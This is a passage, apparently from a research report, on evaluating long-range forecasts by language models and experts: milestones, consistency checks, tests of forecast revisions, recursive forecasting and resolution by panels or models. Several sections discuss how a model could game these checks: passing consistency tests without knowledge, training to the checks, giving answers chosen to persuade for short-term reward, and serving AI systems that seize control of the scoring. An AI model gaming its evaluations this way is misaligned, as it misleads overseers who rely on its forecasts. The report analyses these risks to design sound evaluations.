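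In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice defined a valid surrogate as one for which a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint (*Informed decision-making*). His main condition is that, among patients with the same surrogate result, the treatment they received makes no further difference to their risk. This condition did not hold for the heart drugs, because patients whose heartbeats the drugs had steadied still died more often.

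The condition applies to forecasting if the choice of forecaster is treated as the treatment and the milestone score as the surrogate. Two forecasters with the same milestone score would then need to have the same expected accuracy on L. A and B don't, unless the true chance of L is halfway between their forecasts. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes Prentice's standard as very high and probably unrealistic even in medicine. Hardly any surrogate would meet it, which is a reason to treat milestone scores as partial evidence.

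Medical researchers can check a surrogate once the true outcomes arrive. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* tests whether relapses in the first year of treatment for multiple sclerosis can stand in for worsening disability at two years. To run a similar check, the planner would need past cases in which inspectors left long enough ago that the outcome is known. If A's 50% is correct, distinguishing it from B's 28% with 80% power at the 5% level takes about 35 independent cases, but countries have expelled nuclear inspectors only a few times.

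She can test part of the link sooner by adding an intermediate question, such as whether the country will enrich uranium to weapons grade by 2032. If the country expels the inspectors in 2028, she can score the forecasts A and B made in advance about enrichment after an expulsion. She still can't score the step from enrichment to a test, or their forecasts for the case in which the inspectors stay.

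### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest study of early accuracy and long-range views is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change and had incentives to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. (On the long-range questions, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rates people on how well they predict each other's forecasts.)

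The groups disagreed widely about the far future. Karger reports that the experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, while the superforecasters put it at 1%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports scores for the 38 of the 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and only 0.18 standard deviations separated the best group of participants from the worst. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did not beat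 the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat predicting no change but not extending the trend.

Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability they gave to what AI systems went on to achieve.

| AI milestone | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
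|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on these four questions but worse on clean energy. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million for superforecasters and 0.60 million for experts. The experts expected faster technological progress in both fields, which made them more accurate on the first four questions and less accurate on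 clean energy. A planner who picks milestones from a single field can easily mistake general optimism about technology for forecasting skill.

The institute found no significant correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and views on any of the long-term risks. With 169 people, chance would rarely produce a correlation beyond ±0.15, so a strong relationship should have been visible. A moderate one could have been missed, because 38 questions measure each person's skill only roughly, and that noise pulls correlations towards zero. The organizers also hadn't chosen the questions for their bearing on extinction. McCaslin and colleagues, several of whom worked on the tournament, say that experts commented on the question set in a fairly unstructured way, which did not identify the most informative questions.

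A more basic obstacle is that people who disagreed about 2100 often agreed about the next few years. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that those most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. As with A and B, better scoring of the early questions could not have separated them from the other forecasters. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030, and the superforecasters and experts disagreed on some of these. For example, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and the experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

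### Milestones proposed by language models

Interviewing experts and writing questions is slow, so the planner may want a model to propose the milestones. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight models do this, using 293 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each market question, the models read the same news articles, and each proposed one yes-or-no question that should resolve within a given 30-day window and change the forecast of the market question. Another model then searched the news to settle the proposed questions. The researchers compared the average market price in the 24 hours before each proposed question resolved with the average in the 24 hours after.

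We can estimate a milestone's value from the price change, even though only one of its two answers occurs. If the price before the milestone resolves, p, is the average of the possible prices afterward, then the squared change (p′ − p)² equals m(1 − m)(a − b)² on average. Dai and colleagues use the entropy version of this estimate and report it in bits.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.016 bits. A random moment in the same window scored 0.007, and the moment of the largest price change, picked in hindsight, scored 0.129. Only three of the eight models beat random timing at the 5% level, without correction for multiple tests. Newer models may do better, because scores rose steeply with general capability (a correlation of 0.90).

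The wording of a milestone question made a large difference to its score. One market question was whether jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6's milestone question was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1's was whether they would arrest and charge one. The arrests moved the market, so Claude's question scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, after traders had already accounted for the news, and DeepSeek's question scored 0.002 bits.

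A price change reflects what traders believe about the link between M and L, and they may be wrong. Since these market questions had resolved, Dai and colleagues could check whether the milestones also helped predict the real outcomes. They told three other models how each milestone had turned out. With Claude Opus 4.6's milestones, the average Brier score of those models improved from 0.198 to 0.176. GPT-5.4's milestones helped only modestly, although they had moved prices nearly as much. Many of GPT-5.4's high-scoring milestones were announcements or statements of intent, which can move prices without being strong evidence about the outcome. For a question about 2045, the planner would see only the price changes and couldn't distinguish a model that had learned what sways traders from one that understood proliferation.

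A model may also misjudge what its own forecasts depend on. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had a model forecast each of 59 college basketball games nine times from a fixed set of scouting reports. They extracted the factual questions on which the nine forecasts disagreed and compared them with those the model had named in advance as likely to matter. After grouping questions with the same meaning, they found that only 13.4% of the groups contained questions from both lists. Randomly shuffling the labels that marked which list each question came from would have given 39.2%. Results were similar for 15 Metaculus questions and, on the basketball games, for three other model families.

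Most of the models were small, and many of the disagreements concerned settled facts, such as a team's performance in an earlier game, so the results are only indirect evidence about milestones. They still give reason to doubt that a model's stated P(L | M) matches the probability it would give L after learning that M had happened. The planner can check by telling the model, in a fresh session, that M has happened and asking for the probability of L again.

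### Convenient questions, targets and reinterpretation

The events that are easiest to settle often have little to do with L. Anyone can look up a benchmark score, for example, but in the institute's 2023 project, neither near-term economic effects nor progress in many AI capabilities explained much of the disagreement about catastrophe. Editing a question can also weaken its link to L. McCaslin and colleagues sometimes removed conditions to make a "yes" more likely, and an event that meets fewer conditions may be weaker evidence. The planner should therefore ask for P(L | M) and P(L | not M) again once the wording is final.

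Some milestones are convenient because they measure opinion. For example, both groups in the 2023 project would have learned a lot from knowing whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. But a model that is good at predicting expert opinion would score well on such a question without assessing the risk itself.

An indicator can also lose its meaning when people start to act on it. Suppose the ministry treats the presence of inspectors as its main sign of safety. Diplomats may then bargain to keep the inspectors in the country while the weapons program moves to a site they never visit. M doesn't happen, but the forecasters' P(L | not M) assumed that the inspectors' presence would restrain the program. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend clusters of weakly correlated indicators, each with its own connection to the long-range outcome, which makes it harder for one negotiated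 concession to distort the overall assessment.

Once M has resolved, forecasters may reinterpret their earlier forecasts. Tetlock found in earlier research that many experts remembered giving higher probabilities to events that happened than they had given. Written records prevent that, but a forecaster can still offer a new reason for not updating as planned. If the inspectors leave and A raises its forecast only to 30%, instead of the 50% it had given for P(L | M), it can cite other news, such as a change of government. That may be a good reason, because P(L | M) averages over all the circumstances in which M could happen.

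It is hard to tell whether a human expert is giving a good reason or an excuse. With a machine forecaster, the planner can check by keeping a copy of the original model and asking it about L twice, first adding only the news that the inspectors have left and then adding everything else that has happened since. If the first answer is already 30%, the change of government can't be the explanation.

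## Checking coherence and scoring against the system's own later forecasts

Some errors in a long-range forecast show up as soon as the model gives it. Suppose a model puts the chance that another country will test a nuclear weapon at 30% by the end of 2040 and 25% by the end of 2050. A test by 2040 is also a test by 2050, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong. A planner who asks the same question every month can also check whether the answers drift in a predictable direction, which they shouldn't.

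### Ten rules of probability

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues automated the first kind of test in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They took some base questions from forecasting platforms and had models write others, then used GPT-4o to combine them into sets whose answers must obey a rule of probability. For example, GPT-4o took a question about a US law on AI in energy management and one about a national AI policy in Canada, and wrote a third about whether both would happen before 2028. To avoid absurd pairs, such as SpaceX's value and Sri Lanka's rice harvest, the researchers had a model rate how relevant the questions were to each other and kept the 200 highest-rated of 2,000 combinations for each rule. They used another model call to reject sets with faulty logic. The forecaster answered each question separately, so it couldn't adjust one answer to fit another.

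The researchers measure a violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster, whose probabilities serve as opening prices. A trader who moves a price from p to p′ gains ln(p′/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. If the forecaster gives a 30% chance of a test by 2040 and a 25% chance of one by 2050, the trader does best by moving both prices to 27.4%. That earns 0.003 if a test happens by 2040 or if none happens by 2050, and 0.129 if the first test comes in between.

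Because a model's answers vary a little from run to run, Paleka and colleagues count a contradiction as a failure only when a trader could make a profit of at least 0.01 from it. A forecaster that gave 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite would allow about that much. The contradiction about 2040 and 2050 would allow less, so it would pass. The same five-point gap between 6% and 1% would yield 0.022 and fail, so the measure is stricter about rare events.

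They ran the checks on forecasters built on eight models from 2024 and compared the results with the forecasters' Brier scores on questions that resolved between May and August of that year. In the table, a positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate. The last column gives GPT-4o's failure rate on a separate set of questions that resolve by 2028.

| Rule | What must hold for events X and Y | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions | GPT-4o failures, 2028 questions |
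|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(X) + P(not X) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | 49% |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of X get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 | 37% |
| Consequence | If X implies Y, P(X) ≤ P(Y) | 0.51 | 0.21 | 7% |
| And | P(X and Y) is no higher than P(X) or P(Y), and no lower than P(X) + P(Y) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 23% |
| Or | P(X or Y) is no lower than P(X) or P(Y), and no higher than their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 | 36% |
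| And-or | P(X) + P(Y) = P(X or Y) + P(X and Y) | 0.20 | 0.02 | 46% |
| But | P(X or Y) = P(X) + P(Y but not X) | 0.20 | 0.63 | 58% |
| Conditional | P(X) P(Y given X) = P(X and Y) | 0.92 | 0.71 | 66% |
| Double conditional | The same rule for a chain of three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | 65% |
| Expected evidence | P(X) = P(Y) P(X given Y) + P(not Y) P(X given not Y) | 0.20 | −0.11 | 35% |
| All ten together | | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

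The two conditional rules predicted accuracy best on both sets of questions. The rule about deadlines (consequence) predicted it less well, and expected evidence, the identity behind the value of a milestone, hardly predicted it at all. The ten checks together did only slightly better than a general exam, MMLU, on which the models' error rates had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. All the questions resolved within months, so these correlations are weak evidence about forecasts for 2045.

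The 2028 collection may eventually help with that. It has 900 questions, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union, and 3,000 sets built from them. Once the questions resolve, anyone who kept several models' 2024 forecasts can check whether the more consistent models were also more accurate three years ahead.

### Consistency as a target

A forecaster can easily become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a version of GPT-4o-mini that generated related questions and replaced its original answers with the trader's prices, which would, for instance, change answers of 30% and 25% both to 27.4%. It became more consistent on the rules used for the correction, but neither its consistency on other rules nor its accuracy reliably improved. A laboratory that trained a model to pass the checks could get the same result.

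Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, went the other way, training for accuracy and then measuring consistency. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles and 2,000 from Metaculus. The training rewarded correct answers and well-calibrated probabilities, and no part of it concerned consistency. On the 2028 collection, the trader's average profit fell by 15%. (The main text gives an improvement of 44%, but the scores for the ten rules in the appendix average out to 15%.)

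Violations shrank by 75% on the "and" rule and 67% on the deadline rule, but grew by 46% on negation. On the conditional and double conditional rules, which had been the best guides to accuracy in 2024, they shrank by only 15% and 3%. So training on short-range questions changed how the model handled long-range ones, mostly by reducing simple contradictions. These changes do not establish whether its forecasts for 2028 are any more accurate.

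### Revisions in a predictable direction

A model's forecast today should equal the average, weighted by likelihood, of the forecasts it might give next year. If that average is 40%, the model should forecast 40% now, even though news may later move its forecast up or down.

This also limits how much the answer should move. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure a forecaster's uncertainty by p(1 − p), the same variance that a useful milestone reduces. They show that for a rational forecaster, the expected sum of squared revisions equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

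Suppose a model now gives a 30% chance of a nuclear test by 2045, so its uncertainty, measured as variance, is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Its 2028 forecast will take into account whether talks with a country that may be developing a bomb have failed.

| | Talks fail | Talks succeed | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% | 75% | |
| New forecast | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| Squared revision | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
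| Remaining uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The expected squared revision is 0.03, and uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.21 to an expected 0.18. No uncertainty will remain by the end of 2045, so the squared revisions up to then should add up to 0.21 on average. If the model's forecast goes from 30% to 50% and back twice in the next two years, its squared revisions will already total 0.16, but the forecast will be as uncertain as it was at the start.

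The proof takes one line of algebra. For a revision from p to p′, the squared revision minus the fall in uncertainty is

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (1 − 2p)(p′ − p).

If the average revision is zero at every starting value of p, the right-hand side also averages zero. Its average is positive when forecasts tend to move back towards 50%, which is a sign of overreaction to news, and negative when they tend to move further from 50%, as happens when a forecaster becomes entrenched. A general upward drift can go undetected because its effects on forecasts above and below 50% can cancel out.

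The planner can apply the test before 2045 because the equality holds between any two dates, as *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) emphasizes. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) develops a related test, which also needs only the revisions, for forecasts of a number such as the size of an arsenal.

However, she needs many questions. Even by the tightest bound that Augenblick and Rabin prove, it would take more than 200 ten-point moves in a single forecast starting at 50% before she could call it irrational with 95% confidence. To test the average of many forecasts, they recommend squared revisions totalling at least 3, equivalent to 300 ten-point moves. Their own data, from over 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, far exceeded that total. On average, those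 people's forecasts moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell.

### Testing the revisions of language models

For language models, the direction of the error depends on the task. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) followed six models as they reasoned step by step, with GPT-4o judging the probability implied at each step, and estimated how strongly the current probability predicted the next change. The 54 setups covered forecasting, value-laden questions and reviews of scientific papers. In 51 of them, the higher a model's probability was, the more it tended to rise. On forecasting questions the average slope was 0.037, so a forecast of 80% would rise by about two percentage points more per step than one of 30%.

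They also found that setups with more predictable revisions had worse Brier scores. This is direct evidence that a test without outcomes can provide some information about accuracy, although many of the forecasts were no better than always answering 50%. The models were also reconsidering information they already had, whereas the planner cares about how a model responds to years of news.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, found the opposite error when new data did arrive. Five frontier models chose experiments in chemistry and biology, and all five overreacted to the results. In contrast, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that every model it tested updated too little, though larger models came closer to the right amount. The planner would have to run the test on geopolitical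 questions, since she can't assume that a model's error there will match its error in a laboratory.

She would also have to separate real revisions from noise. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), two runs of the same small forecaster on the same questions differed by an average of six points. Noise of that size adds at least 0.06² = 0.0036 to the squared revisions each time she repeats a question. Over two years of monthly repeats, it would add at least 0.086, about 40% of the total that a forecast of 30% should accumulate by 2045. Averaging ten runs each month would remove nine-tenths of that added amount.

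Akke and colleagues simulated a perfectly rational agent and added random errors to its stated probabilities, at about the level they had measured in their language models. The standard test wrongly found that the agent overreacted. Their correction uses the fact that a random error in June's answer pushes the May-to-June and June-to-July revisions in opposite directions. The corrected test no longer found overreaction in the simulated agent, but still found it in the language models.

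### Passing without knowing anything

A model that answers 30% to every question satisfies six of the ten consistency rules. It breaks the other four; for instance, an event and its opposite can't both have a 30% chance. But it could satisfy all ten by treating unrelated events as independent, giving each a 30% chance, and calculating the rest: 70% that an event doesn't happen, 9% that two both happen and 51% that at least one does. It would also pass the revision test for years, because its answers never move and its uncertainty never falls, so both sides of the equality are zero. It would fail only once the questions began to resolve, and only if the share of events that happened wasn't 30%.

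A model can also do well on this test by copying a sensible consensus. Augenblick and Rabin found that prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved almost exactly as much as they should, after removing rapid changes that looked like trading noise. A model that repeated those prices would do equally well. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) instead compares a model's revisions with those of human forecasters. That comparison would detect the model that always says 30%, but would favor copying even more directly.

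### Grading a forecast with the next one

The planner could also grade the model's 2026 answer against its 2028 answer, which will be based on more information. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) offers some support on a much shorter timescale. As one forecasting agent researched 126 questions modeled on Polymarket's, its average Brier score improved from 0.187 to 0.153. But under this method, a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score of zero and rank ahead of the rational forecaster in the example about talks, which would average 0.03.

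The method may be more useful for getting an honest forecast from a single model. *Recursive forecasting*, a proposal by Arun that the AI safety organization Redwood Research published in April 2026, considers a model that pursues only rewards it will receive soon after answering. During training, developers could check its one-month forecasts against events, but could grade its three-month forecasts only on how convincing they looked. Even if such a model could forecast three months ahead, it might give an answer that is merely persuasive.

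Arun's solution is to split the long forecast into short ones, each of which predicts the next. His example is a presidential election on November 7, 2032. With invented probabilities for one candidate, the chain would run as follows:

1. On August 7, the model predicts what it will say on September 7 about its October forecast. It answers 52%.
2. On September 7, it predicts its October forecast and answers 58%. The August answer scores (0.52 − 0.58)² = 0.0036.
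3. On October 7, it gives the candidate a 61% chance of winning. The September answer scores (0.58 − 0.61)² = 0.0009.
4. On November 7, the candidate wins. The October answer scores (0.61 − 1)² = 0.1521.

The model now gets a reward within a month of every answer. In October, it maximizes its expected reward by reporting its real estimate of the candidate's chances. Given that, its best prediction in September of the October forecast is its current estimate, so reporting that estimate is also best in September. The same reasoning applies to August.

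This closely resembles temporal-difference learning, a standard way of training a system to estimate future rewards from its own later estimates. The rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

In the election example, V(s) is the August forecast and V(s′) is the September one. The immediate reward r is zero because there is no result yet, and the discount factor γ is 1 because a later result counts in full. With a learning rate α of 0.1, the August forecast would move from 52% to 52.6%, a tenth of the way to September's 58%. Temporal-difference learning uses such steps to make a system more capable. Arun mainly wants to give an already capable model a reason to try, so the proposal might work before any training, provided the model believes that the developers will score it this way, but Arun reports no experiments.

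A bias can build up along the chain if the model expects it at every step. Suppose the planner uses yearly links up to 2045, and the model's slight tendency toward high numbers adds two points to each answer. The 2044 forecast will be two points too high. In 2043 the model will predict that inflated figure and add two more points. The 2026 forecast will be 38 points too high, enough to turn 35% into 73%. The bias adds up this way under the Brier score, but under the logarithmic score it multiplies small probabilities, so inflation of 10% a year would turn 1% into about 6%. An error from lack of skill enters only once, at the final forecast, and doesn't compound.

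Arun expects training to correct the build-up, because each answer will be visibly higher than the next. In the example, the developers would see the two-point gap within a year. But they can't see the bias in the final forecast until the outcome is known, which for the planner will be in 2045.

She also can't end the chain in 2028. Without a real outcome at the end, the model could score perfectly with any answer it later repeats, such as 30% at every link. She could let a later expert panel settle the last link, but then the model would be predicting the panel's answer. The developer will probably replace the model several times before 2045, so each model would have to predict its successor's answers, which is close to scoring forecasters against each other. People would also have to keep control of the scoring throughout. Arun notes that if AI systems took it over, an earlier model would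 have an incentive to predict whatever those systems would reward.

Finally, a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. A published election forecast might sway voters. In another of Arun's examples, several AI laboratories ask a model whether their competitors will remain cautious. It predicts that most will speed up, and each laboratory speeds up in response, which helps make the forecast come true. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that existing evaluations have not established such effects, even in markets, where they seem especially likely. The planner's forecast could have the opposite effect if a 35% chance of a nuclear test persuades her ministry to offer a security guarantee that prevents one. She could ask for the probability assuming nobody acts on the forecast, but if the ministry did act, the outcome could no longer resolve the question.

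## Having a later expert panel decide the outcome

A chain of forecasts needs to end in something the model doesn't control, and a group of experts could provide it by either judging what happened or making a later forecast. For example, if seismographs record a small underground explosion in 2043 in a country that denies having tested anything, a panel could decide whether it was a nuclear test. Alternatively, specialists could meet in 2030, before any such explosion, and estimate the chance of a test by 2045. The planner could then score the model's 2026 answer against that estimate.

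A panel's verdict on what happened allows questions that nobody can word exactly, though it doesn't shorten the wait. If the panel instead estimates the outcome early, the wait falls from nineteen years to four, but the estimate is only another forecast. Some questions call for a mix of verdict and estimate. *Long list of AI questions* includes one on whether at least 15% of US patents will be for designs generated mainly by AI, to be settled by the "best estimate" of a resolution council. The patents will exist by then, but perhaps nobody will have counted the ones that AI designed.

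### What graders have made of old forecasts

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade the list. The experts used a scale from 1 ("Bingo") through 3 ("Not Yet") to 5 ("What?"), which Muehlhauser (2016) describes in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower, and about 45% of the forecasts met that standard. The futurist Andy Hines later graded the same list alone.

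*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) evaluates 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020, taken from 1990s works that include one novel. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the predictions, giving partial credit to those that were partly right.

| Forecasts | Grader | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener, for 2000 | Albright's eight judges | Average grade of 2 or lower | about 45% |
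| Kahn and Wiener, for 2000 | Hines | Clearly happened | 49% |
| Kahn and Wiener, for 2000 | Hines | Clearly happened, or came close | 74% |
| Military technology, for 2020 | Ten Army scientists | Average credit | 76% |
| Military technology, for 2020 | Ten Army scientists | At least half true | 81% |
| Military technology, for 2020 | Kott and Perconti | A promising direction of research | 89% |

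These rates depend as much on the rubrics as on the forecasters. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if a prototype had passed its tests in any country, even if no army used it. They also cite an evaluation that required each technology to arrive within 30% of the predicted time span, and by that standard, only 14% of long-range forecasts succeeded.

Some conclusions hold up even though the success rate depends on the rubric. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the forecasts on their list. Muehlhauser takes that as their expected success rate, and if he is right, they were overconfident even by Hines's lenient count. Both panels also found information technology easier to predict. Albright's judges rated about 80% of the computing and communication forecasts as correct, and no more than half in any other field. The Army scientists gave information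 technologies an average of 0.87 and weapons, vehicles and armor 0.65. So a panel's grades may support a ranking even when the success rate depends too much on the rubric to test calibration.

### Setting up the panel

The planner should choose the panelists before anyone knows how the question is turning out, and leave out anyone whose forecasts are under review. Hines reports that the futurist Ray Kurzweil graded 78% of his own predictions as right, whereas Luu, an outside grader, put the figure at 7%. The gap is large, though they may have graded different predictions. Kott and Perconti's graders had not made the forecasts, but they all worked for the army whose technology they were grading.

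A panel that gives an estimate should also meet late enough for new evidence to have come in. Kott and Perconti published their grades in 2018, two years before the deadline, so some of the technologies they marked as missing could still have arrived. In the planner's case, the panel might meet in 2030, after her 2028 milestones have resolved.

A panel giving a verdict shouldn't see the forecasts. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, extracted 237 predicted events from 14 intelligence documents. They gave raters the events without the documents or any sign of whether the writers had expected them to happen. If the panel is giving an estimate, hiding everything is harder to justify, because the model may have found evidence that the panel should consider. The planner could collect the panel's estimates, show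 it the model's evidence without the probability, then collect estimates again and keep both sets.

A rubric should score whether something happened separately from whether it was clever to predict it. Albright's scale mixed the two. If four judges gave a forecast 1 and four gave it 3, the average was 2 and the forecast counted as accurate. If the first four gave it 2 ("Okay") instead, the average was 2.5 and the forecast did not count as accurate, even though the judges were split in the same way over whether the innovation had arrived.

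Vague wording produces most of the disagreement. Albright's judges agreed on satellite broadcasts to home receivers but not on "new techniques for keeping physically fit". One event in Lehner and colleagues' study was that Syria would take "less than adequate measures" against foreign fighters. When two of their raters both gave a definite answer, they agreed 79% of the time, and 50 of the 237 events ended up without a verdict. Dropping such events makes the forecasts look clearer than they were.

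Kott and Perconti settled disagreements by following the prevailing view, giving more weight to the graders who knew the field best. On whether a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned, six graders gave full credit, one gave 0.7 and one gave no credit. The planner should keep every individual answer, because she will need splits like this one to estimate how often the panel makes mistakes, and a single agreed verdict would hide them.

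She also needs a plan in case the panel dissolves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives forecasts of whether most members of its expert panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The panel began in 2025 and depends on donors, and few of its current members will be alive in 2100. The institute has a fallback for at least some questions. According to Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, if the study meant to settle that question isn't repeated, a panel appointed by the institute may choose a similar one.

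The planner could name a successor body and a rule for filling vacancies, in case the panel cannot finish its work. Canceling the question instead would be risky. If the question is whether a nuclear test will occur, a test might lead to a war that also ends the panel's work. The canceled questions would then include a disproportionate number whose answer was "yes".

### A panel that predicts its own votes

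The institute's panel also shows how easy it is to get the wording wrong. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe LEAP, a series of monthly surveys of 339 experts. One question gives slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the first version of their report, they wrote that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

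Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, quotes the survey question, which was "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030. The answer is a predicted share of votes, not a probability. Someone can predict that a candidate will get 55% of the vote while being 90% sure that the candidate will win.

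An example adapted from titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows the size of the difference. Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The institute scores answers by squared error, so her best answer is the share she expects on average, 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%. Someone with the same expectations about the panel who answered 23% would believe the chance of rapid progress was only about 5%.

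One of the report's authors argued that the answers can be treated as probabilities because the panel's votes stand in for the outcome. Bouchard asked how that could work for a question such as what share of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a particular volcano has erupted, since the true share will be close to 0% or 100%. Under squared error, someone who thinks an eruption has a 51% chance, and expects every volcanologist to get it right, does best by answering 51%. The defense therefore works for the volcano question, but not for scenarios over which the panel will probably split.

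This approach also assumes that respondents understood the question. At least one superforecaster admitted that he had misunderstood it, and titotal suspects that many others did too. The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". In a later question about artificial general intelligence, the institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, and the median expert gave 80%.

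Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, gave titotal another reason for asking people what the panel will say. An expert may be set on choosing "rapid" whatever happens, but researchers can still learn from his prediction of what his colleagues will say, and can reward him if he is right. His prediction can be ambiguous, though. If he gives a 50% chance that the panel will choose "rapid", he may trust the panel and be unsure about AI, or he may think the panel votes at random. titotal therefore recommends also asking people for their own probability, even though nobody can score it. The planner can likewise ask a model what will happen and what the panel will say, as two separate questions.

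### Language models as resolvers

Panels are slow and expensive, and language models could give the verdicts instead. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, tried this on 1,499 questions about late 2025. Three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro searched the web for each answer, and Claude Opus 4.5 settled the 131 questions on which they disagreed. A human expert then resolved a random sample of 100 questions, taking an average of 13 minutes each. The system had made four errors on these questions, giving two wrong answers and failing to annul two questions. Allowing for the small sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

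Even a 5% error rate can be too high for the planner's purposes. Suppose only 2% of the events in a set of questions happen, and a resolver gets 5% of answers wrong in each direction. It will report that 6.8% of the events happened, and almost three-quarters of those reports will be false. The agents were also weakest at confirming that something obscure had not happened, because a search that finds nothing proves little. For example, they wrongly resolved a question about additions to a US sanctions list, which they could have settled only by working through a database.

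The larger problem is that this figure measures accuracy at looking up answers. Bosse and colleagues started with 14,073 candidate questions and kept only those that other agents had rated "great" for lack of ambiguity and "very certainly" resolvable by machine. Nearly all the remaining questions had a published answer. A question such as whether a government has backed down would have failed both filters.

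On a question like that, the expert's answer is an opinion. If a model agreed with an expert on 95 of 100 such questions, that would show how closely it resembled the expert, and a model trained on what experts write could reach that level of agreement by mimicking their consensus. Human raters in the study by Lehner and colleagues agreed with each other on only 79% of vague events, so a model that matched one of them 95% of the time might even have picked up that rater's quirks.

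Adding more agents helps less than adding independent people. The two Gemini agents with identical instructions disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the one given different instructions on 100 or more. If the forecaster is a version of the same model, it may share the resolvers' mistakes. The planner can still use agents to collect documents and check dates, and leave the judgment to people.

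### Correcting for random mistakes

If a panel's mistakes are random and the planner knows how frequent they are, she can correct the scores. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, give the method. Let S(p, 1) be the score of a forecast p if the event happened and S(p, 0) the score if it didn't. The panel's verdict is z, also 1 or 0, and it is wrong with probability e, which must be below one-half. The corrected score is

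[(1 − e) S(p, z) − e S(p, 1 − z)] / (1 − 2e).

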